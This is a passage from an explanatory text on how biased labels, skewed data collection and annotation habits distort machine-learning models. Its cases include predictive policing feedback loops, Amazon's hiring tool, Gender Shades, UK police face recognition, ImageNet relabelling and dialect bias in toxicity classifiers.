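Caruana and colleagues later fitted a new kind of model to 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. It gave a patient who died a higher score than one who survived about 86% of the time, slightly better than four alternatives. It also treated asthma as protective, and apparently did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

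The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it came from doctors' judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, reports that the doctors thought this was "probably" what had happened. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the dataset's 46 features records intensive care, so the data cannot separate the two effects.

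A developer can delete the asthma curve from the readable model, which only makes the model ignore asthma, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical knowledge, since measuring it directly would mean withholding care from people who need it. The researchers on the 1990s project could also have repaired their neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They abandoned the networks, although these were their most accurate models, because nobody could tell what other similar rules they contained.

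Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care.

### Predicting crimes that police record

When police use a model to plan patrols, its predictions affect the labels it will learn from next. Officers record offences they see, and they see more where they patrol more. A new policy can also change the records. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy (Isaac, 2018, *Human in the Loop*).

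*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits a district with a probability equal to its share of past crime records, and any crime the officer finds there adds a record. For example, district A might start with six records and district B with four, while a visit to either finds a crime 10% of the time. Over the next 100 days, the officer spends about 60 days in A and 40 in B, and records about six crimes in A and four in B. The totals are then about 12 and 8, still a 60/40 split. The new records seem to confirm that A has more crime, although a visit to either district is equally likely to find one.

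Nothing in this process pulls the patrols back to an even split. A's share eventually settles at a random value, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

If the crime rates differ, the process exaggerates the difference. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their time in B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%. Visits to B find slightly more crime on average, and the extra records lead to more visits there.

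"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If both districts start with ten records and none expire, the average growth follows

$$\frac{n_B}{10} = \left(\frac{n_A}{10}\right)^{1.1},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of records. District A would need about 35 billion records before B received 90% of the patrols. With a difference this small, luck in the first few records matters far more than the crime rates do.

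The feedback loop develops faster when crime rates differ more between districts and when old records disappear sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, that had 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. If patrols had matched crime rates, the busier district would have received 56.7% of them, but in the simulation its share moved towards 100%. Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the police patrol. If such reports make up half the weight of the data and reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, about three points more than its share of crime.

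Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding more records from the places police visit more. In the example with identical districts, this means keeping 40% of the six new records from A and 60% of the four from B, which leaves an average of 2.4 from each. The correction works in their simulations, but it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations as in the places outside them. Drug use, estimated for each neighbourhood from a national survey, was fairly even across the city. To simulate patrols, Lum and Isaac gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a vendor of policing software, and obtained its predictions for every day of 2011. The algorithm would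 have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent simulated patrols, its predictions became increasingly concentrated in those places.

PredPol did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that drug offences were useful because police records of them can be compared with health surveys. Lum also argues that using all crime reports instead of arrests would not remove the bias, because residents of some neighbourhoods report crimes more readily than others.

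Evidence from working systems is less clear. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Officers received a map made by an algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others, with the days assigned at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The Markup (2021) describes the study as research by PredPol's founders. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that results could be worse with arrest data. The trial could not show whether arrests were biased under both methods. Because the two methods alternated within the same divisions, it was also poorly suited to detecting bias that builds up in the records over time.

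Journalists later obtained predictions that PredPol had delivered to police. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* reports that, across 38 jurisdictions, the software predicted crime more often in areas with fewer white residents. Either a feedback loop or a difference in reported crime that predated the software's use would produce this pattern.

### Amazon's hiring tool

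Amazon's abandoned hiring tool also learned from past human behaviour, but the public evidence about it is thin. It comes mainly from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. They said that a team in Edinburgh had worked since 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using about 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

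Amazon edited the models to be neutral to those terms but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed", already raised an applicant's rating. Gender bias was only one of the reported reasons for the project's failure. The models also recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

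Dastin reports that the models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but does not say what label they were trained to predict. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, the models were copying past hiring decisions. If the software instead scored how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women among applicants could have been enough to produce the bias. The report does not give error rates or the size of the penalty. Amazon said that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown whether any applicant lost a job because of the tool.

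### Another label, several labels or no model

Developers often use a proxy because they lack adequate data on the outcome itself, so telling them to predict that outcome instead is little help. No single number measures health, an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and police have no complete local record of crime.

Developers may still be able to find a closer proxy. The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm kept its data and training method and changed only the label, though this required people who understood both medicine and the records. The choice of label also depends on the decision that follows. If a programme should go to those who would benefit most, the ideal target is its expected effect, $E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X]$. Hospitals that select the sickest patients assume that these patients will benefit most.

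Training models on several labels is informative even when none of the labels is right. The three models in the hospital experiment selected groups with broadly similar later costs and illnesses but very different racial compositions, a difference that was visible without a true measure of health. The hospital would then have to choose between the labels openly, or combine them and justify the weights. Agreement between the models would have been weaker evidence, because bills and diagnoses both depend on access to a doctor and can share the same distortion.

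*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a related check for a finished model. After recalibration for each outcome, the model's scores should predict the intended target better than they predict a sensitive attribute such as race. Failing this check is evidence against the model, but passing does not establish that the model measures the right thing.

A developer who has to use a biased label can limit the model's inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) bases predictions on criteria that experts define for the outcome of interest. For example, a hiring model might receive a rating of programming experience but not the name of a chess club. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) offers some experimental support for restricting inputs. Biased labels did the most harm in datasets where other features strongly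 revealed a person's protected group, and had no significant effect on the study's fairness measure in two datasets where those features did not. But even with restricted inputs, the model learns from the biased labels how much weight to give each criterion.

The remaining choice is to build no model, or to stop using one, as Amazon did. Someone must still decide whom to enrol or hire and where to patrol, often from the same records. Doctors at the hospital departed only slightly from the biased scores, and Lum and Isaac acknowledge that police analysts often worked from the data that now goes into the software. They still see a reason to prefer the analysts. The public can expect a police chief to justify a decision, whereas software can make the same decision look scientific and neutral even when the records behind it are neither.

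## Choosing which examples to include

Even a perfect label is useful only for the kinds of case that someone collects. Developers decide which population the model should serve and where to look for examples. Some people then take part and others don't, and a person or a program filters what comes in. The Census set lost examples at both of these later stages because some field workers did not return the form and a program failed to extract many of the digits.

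Losses at successive stages multiply. If group $g$ has share $s_g$ of the population and a fraction $k_g$ of its cases survives every stage, its share of the finished dataset is

$$\frac{s_g k_g}{\sum_h s_h k_h}.$$

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population. Its members are half as likely as other people to appear in the source, and half as likely to take part once they appear there. Then $k_g$ is a quarter of its value for everyone else, and the group's share of the dataset is $0.0125/0.9625$, or about 1.3%.

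### Small groups and the average error

Suppose a group supplies 2% of the examples, and a classifier is wrong about 31% of them but only 1% of the rest. Its average error is

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 31\% = 1.6\%.$$

Cutting the small group's error from 31% to 1% would lower the average error to 1%. Cutting everyone else's error from 1% to 0.4%, while leaving the small group at 31%, would have almost exactly the same effect on the average. Average-loss training therefore treats the two improvements as practically equal. Under this method, a change that adds ten errors per hundred in the small group still counts as an improvement if it removes slightly more than 0.2 per hundred elsewhere.

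The small group's error is also harder to measure. A test set of 10,000 would contain 200 of its members, so its 31% error rate would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for everyone else.

Including equal numbers of examples from each group balances a dataset, but a classifier may still make more errors on some groups because their examples are more varied or harder to tell apart. When NIST trained and tested a classifier separately on digits written by equal numbers of Census workers and students, the classifier still made more errors on the students' digits.

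A more varied group may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy. In a simple model, the error on group A is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after training on $n$ examples from that group, and the error on the more varied group B is $2/\sqrt{n}$. With 25,000 examples of each, the errors are about 0.6% and 1.3%. To make them equal, B needs four times as many examples as A. With 40,000 of B and 10,000 of A, for instance, both errors are 1%. This split makes the classifier less accurate on A, which a developer could avoid by collecting more examples of B without discarding any of A. More examples cannot restore information that the images lack, such as detail in underexposed faces.

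### Gender Shades

By 2017 several companies were selling software that labelled a photographed face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined whether public benchmarks included enough dark-skinned people to show how well such software worked for them. It classified skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted the first three steps as lighter. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

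Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it, and lighter-skinned men, the largest of the four groups, made up 30.3%. They ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives error rates from both rounds.

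| Product | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The make-up of the test set strongly affects how visible the problem is. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the test set, and IBM's error rate on them is 34.7%, so they account for $0.213 \times 34.7 = 7.4$ of the 12.1 points in its overall error. In IJB-A, where their share is 4.4%, the same error rate would have added only 1.5 points.

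The first audit did not establish why the products failed. IJB-A and Adience are public benchmarks, and the companies had not published their own training sets. Microsoft said it had since expanded its training and test data, with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and had improved the classifier. The fall in the classifier's error rate fits the view that poor coverage in the training data was a large part of the problem, but the other changes may also have contributed.

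The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. On darker-skinned women, Amazon's product was wrong 31.4% of the time and Kairos's 22.5%. Publicity may therefore have spurred the three original companies to act, although they also knew what kind of test to expect. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that inferred gender.

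### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Face recognition is the task of determining whether two photographs show the same person, which is different from guessing gender. The software gives each pair a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. NIST calls a match between photographs of two different people a false positive.

NIST's large 2019 study of demographic differences found wide gaps in false positives. The Security Industry Association, a trade body with a stake in the findings, acknowledges in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but points out that nearly all the rates outside Somalia were still below 1%. That is more reassuring for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, than for searching a database. At a false match rate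 of one in a million, a search of 180,000 photographs would return 0.18 wrong faces on average, and a search of 19 million would return 19.

The NIST study also found that most algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for white ones, but a number of algorithms developed in China did not. Their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces, although NIST did not inspect the training sets.

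*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's latest results for one-to-one comparison, although the ranking of companies changed. Individual products have improved, however. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the German company Cognitec reduced its false matches between 2018 and 2024 for older West African women, the group with the most errors.

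British police were still using an older Cognitec product to search the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month, covering about 19 million photographs taken of people at police stations. The government commissioned a test, which the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes in detail.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). In 3,513 searches the database contained the volunteer's photograph, and with no threshold the software ranked it first 3,510 times. A test with only such searches would have shown practically no difference between groups.

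The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, for volunteers who were not in the database, so any face the software returned was a false positive. The table shows how often this happened at each threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False positives, all searches | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
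| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself, so the exact ratio between these rates means little, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software then found unequal shares of the volunteers who were in the database: 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

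The Home Office summary reports that the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces lobbied successfully after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, more than a year before the report came out.

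Each group had the same number of photographs in the searched database, so unequal numbers there cannot explain the gap. The laboratory did not report what data Cognitec used to train the software, so the cause remains unknown. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, names the technology's design, its training data and the make-up of the list that police search as possible sources of bias.

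The choice of whose photographs to search for also affects who is wrongly matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people ranked first and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. An innocent Black woman's risk of appearing in the results therefore depends on how often police search for Black women, as well as on the software.

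A replacement from the French company Idemia did much better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no incorrect match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between these values gave no errors for any group.

At a threshold low enough to give a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the variation across the six groups was not quite statistically significant. The perfect result came from a test that included only 60 Black women, and if none of 60 people produces a false positive, the true share who would could still be as high as about 5%. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.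 In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to also use other evidence when choosing the settings, and to monitor the results.

Police also use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises a test of one such product at three thresholds. Group differences were not statistically significant at the two higher thresholds, and the summary gives no result for the lowest.

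Police inspectors returned to the database searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that they found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. As an official safeguard, trained staff are supposed to check every result and look for other evidence. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on a match without enough further enquiry.

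### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Coverage also varies by country. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States, but only about 1% from China and 2% from India. ImageNet's makers had searched the web for pictures of each object, and the web contains far more photographs from some countries than from others.

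DeVries and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, measured a likely consequence. They used pictures from Dollar Street, a project that photographed everyday items in homes around the world and recorded each household's income. They ran the pictures through six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, and counted an answer as correct if any of the top five labels fitted.

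DeVries and colleagues found that object-recognition systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. The researchers attributed some errors to objects that looked different, such as a bar of soap in a Nepalese home that systems mistook for food, and others to unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes outside a bathroom. Because they identified these causes by looking at the errors, they could not separate the effect of missing training images from the possible effect of some photographs being harder to recognize.

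Better models have not reliably narrowed the gap in accuracy between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards et al., 2023) tested nearly 100 models on household objects from different regions. Even models trained on very large web collections had gaps of 7 to 20 percentage points, and the gap for the best models was more than three times that for the weakest. The gap can grow even when a model improves everywhere, if it improves most in Europe. In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative images cut the gap by over two-thirds. This suggests that the models had already learned many of the necessary visual features but were not using them well for homes outside the richest regions.

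### Programs that filter web data

Developers of large models collect far more web pages than anyone could read, so they use programs to decide what to keep. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the filter for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The filter used a classifier trained to distinguish text in selected sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. The classifier gave each page a score $q$, between 0 and 1, for how much it resembled the selected sources, and this resemblance served as a proxy for quality.

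The filter kept pages at random, with a probability that rose steeply with the score. The published rule works out at

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-q)^{-9}.$$

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, while a page that scored 0.7 had only a 9% chance. A community whose writing scores slightly lower on average can lose most of its share of the training set.

Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from high school newspapers across the United States. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track the factual reliability of news sources or the literary acclaim of books, which weakens the defense that it favored those articles for their quality. The study measured only how the filter scored text. A further experiment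 could train language models on both the filtered and the unfiltered text to measure how much worse filtering makes them work for people whose writing scored low.

Filters for captioned images often rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) audits such a filter on CommonPool, a research collection whose largest version has 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The usual version of the filter keeps roughly the best-scoring 30% of pairs. The filter excluded material relating to several groups at higher rates, including LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

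Some of these groups were already scarce before filtering. If a group makes up 2% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs but 30% of the rest, its share falls to about 1.3%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification. They identified groups largely with automatic tools that estimate age or gender from a picture or look for words in a caption, so the exact rates depend on how accurate those tools are.

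Auditing the filters is more practical than removing them, which would bring back spam, broken captions and other useless material. A developer can compare each group's share of the data before and after filtering, and change the threshold or the reference texts if some groups lose more than others. Developers rarely make this comparison their main criterion for choosing a filter. Some rely on benchmark scores instead, and even keep only English captions because doing so raises the scores.

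### Collecting images with consent

A developer can also decide in advance whom to include, then ask those people to take part and pay them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) introduces Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use of their photographs and can withdraw. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. The dataset also records details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera.

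These records help developers diagnose errors. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and Xiang and colleagues traced part of the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer with only a gender label might have added more images of women, but one who knows about the hairstyles can look for the particular ones that cause errors.

Collecting images this way is expensive because someone has to recruit and pay participants in many countries, check what they send and keep track of consent. CommonPool has more than a million times as many images as FHIBE. Collecting that many with consent would cost $12.8 billion even at a hypothetical dollar per image, which is far too little to cover the work. Sony therefore offers FHIBE, which is much too small to train a large image model from scratch, mainly for measuring and reducing bias. Volunteers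 who photograph themselves for payment also don't represent everyone a street camera might record.

### Attributes that nobody balanced

A dataset balanced on gender and skin colour is still skewed in other ways, and can be skewed even in how those two attributes combine. A set of 100 people can have 50 women and 50 people with darker skin, yet include only five darker-skinned women, if the other 45 people with darker skin are men.

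Balancing every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten attributes with two values each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so even FHIBE would average fewer than two people per combination. Skin colour, age and hairstyle all have more than two values, which raises the number further.

Attributes that nobody recorded can also undo the effect of balancing. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, evened out how often each object or activity appeared with women and with men in a set of photographs. Models trained on the balanced set still exaggerated the association with gender about as much as before. One possible reason is that other things in the pictures, such as children, still appeared more often with one gender, whether or not anyone had labelled them.

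Image quality is an unbalanced attribute of this kind in the British face tests. The laboratory balanced its database by ethnicity and gender, but its volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found police users uploading images that were blurred or showed several faces. If blur raises false positives more for some groups than for others, the laboratory's figures would not reflect the difference.

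Skin colour and gender still matter, since Buolamwini and Gebru found an error rate above 34% by separating just those two. A developer can set minimum numbers for the few combinations where a failure is likely or would do serious harm, and record many more attributes without balancing them. For the police searches, the dataset would need enough Black women to measure a small false positive rate, and enough blurred stills from street cameras to see whether the rate rises on such images.

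## Labelling the examples

Once a developer has chosen the examples, someone has to record an answer for each one. MNIST's labels took almost no extra work, because NIST told people which digits to write. More often, developers hire workers online and give them instructions and a list of allowed answers. When the instructions don't settle which answer to choose, the workers rely on their own habits, and a classifier can learn those habits as easily as it learns the task.

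### Sentences that give the answer away

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise, contradict it, or be neutral, meaning that it could be true or false. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence for each of the three labels. A later dataset, MultiNLI, added premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls.

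*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers used a few quick methods. They made the caption vaguer to write a sentence that followed from it, added a purpose or a reason to write a neutral one, and often negated the caption to contradict it. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers also often wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

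Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. They gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that follows from it. In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with sentences labelled as following from their premise. The neutral example in the instructions ended with a purpose, "to catch a stick".

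Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how far a single word $w$ gives away a label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, "asleep" 0.91 and "sleeping" 0.88. Each such word is rare. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. But there are many such words, and a hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral.

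Both groups then trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair. Without the premise, nobody can know whether a sentence follows from it, so a classifier with no other clues should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
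| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, and the classifier clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest where workers had written the sentences themselves. In three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier did no better than that guess. Software can also leave cues. In one dataset, a program swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences that didn't follow from the original. Of 50 sentences that the classifier correctly labelled as not following, only 10 were grammatical.

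Some of this accuracy comes from knowledge of the world and is harmless. In another of the ten datasets, the classifier correctly judged that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. A person could do the same without reading the premise.

Models given both sentences also seem to use the cues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if their premise-blind classifier got it right and hard if it did not. The best model they tested was right on 86.5% of SNLI overall, 93.4% of the easy pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. Since 67% of the pairs were easy, they accounted for $0.67 \times 93.4 = 62.6$ of the 86.5 points. The model must have learned something from the premises, because 72.7% is far above the one-third expected from guessing. The hard score may understate how much it learned, since the cues in hard pairs tend to point to the wrong label.

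Deleting the easy pairs from the training set doesn't remove the problem. If a developer throws out every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

### Confirming a proposed label

ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, a database of English nouns and their meanings, and typed each one into several image search engines. The search term became the proposed label for every picture it returned. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), image search was only about 10% accurate, so the makers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort the results. Each worker saw one class, its definition and a grid of pictures, and only had to select every picture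 that contained the object.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out that the workers did not know what the other classes were. A worker who was asked whether a picture showed one breed of terrier had no reason to think of the 23 other terriers on ImageNet's list. The researchers asked new workers the same kind of question about 10,000 images, trying several candidate labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the recorded one. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between the candidates side by side. The original workers may therefore have accepted many of the search engines' mistakes.

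The instructions also told workers to ignore other objects in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. Classifiers still returned the recorded label on such images much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. In a typical case, a photograph of a soldier in a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, is labelled "pickelhaube" because somebody searched for that word, even though the uniform fills more of the picture. A classifier can improve its score by learning to prefer the helmet whenever both appear, but this preference has little to do with recognising objects.

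Several teams have since relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing because the official test labels are secret. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that recent models had improved substantially less when measured on the new labels than on the old ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt, training seven annotators for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

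They also found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the images, while earlier relabellings had put this share between 11% and 21.6%. Much of the difference comes from the instructions to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every object, which made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked for small background objects. They later asked only for objects that stand out at first sight.

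Under the new labels, which accept any object the annotators marked, models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 percentage points, while general-purpose models that handle both images and text gained 5 to 6 (GPT-5.4, for example, went from 72.5% to 77.6%). This is probably because the ImageNet-trained models had already learned the old labelling habits, which raised their scores under the old labels. However, the annotators saw suggestions from other models as they worked, and Volkov and colleagues warn that these may have influenced their decisions.

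### Categories of people

The list of possible labels can be flawed before anyone labels a picture. The full ImageNet has 21,841 classes, of which 2,832 describe people, and some of their names, taken from WordNet, are racial or sexual slurs. ImageNet's makers had removed the classes whose definitions were marked as offensive, but missed many others. Ten years later, Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to review the list, and the students flagged 1,593 classes containing 600,040 images. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these classes were offensive in any context and 1,155 could offend depending on how someone used them. The larger group includes classes for religion and sexual orientation.

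Of the 1,239 classes that remained, Yang and colleagues considered only 158 recognisable from a picture. A photograph cannot show whether someone is a philanthropist, for example. A worker who confirms that label has to guess from clothes, age or surroundings, and a classifier trained on these labels learns what the workers thought philanthropists look like.

ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 classes of people from the full dataset. The 1,000-class version did not change, since its only classes of people are scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Older copies remained in circulation. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, looked at 65 models in a popular software library and found that 24 had been trained on the withdrawn 2011 version. Only one had been trained on the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were newer than that version.

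### Dialect and toxicity

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts, and many learn from tweets that online workers have rated. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of such tweets. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of 24,783 tweets, and 0.35 with "abusive" in another of about 100,000.

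Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. For the other classifier, the corresponding figures for tweets wrongly classified as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found systematic racial bias in five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

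The overall accuracy for each dialect would not have shown this. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and on only 87.5% of the others. Workers had labelled more than three quarters of that collection offensive, and the share was higher for African American English, so a classifier that readily labels the dialect offensive usually matches the workers' label. The error rates may also be too low, because if a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that repeats the mistake is counted as correct.

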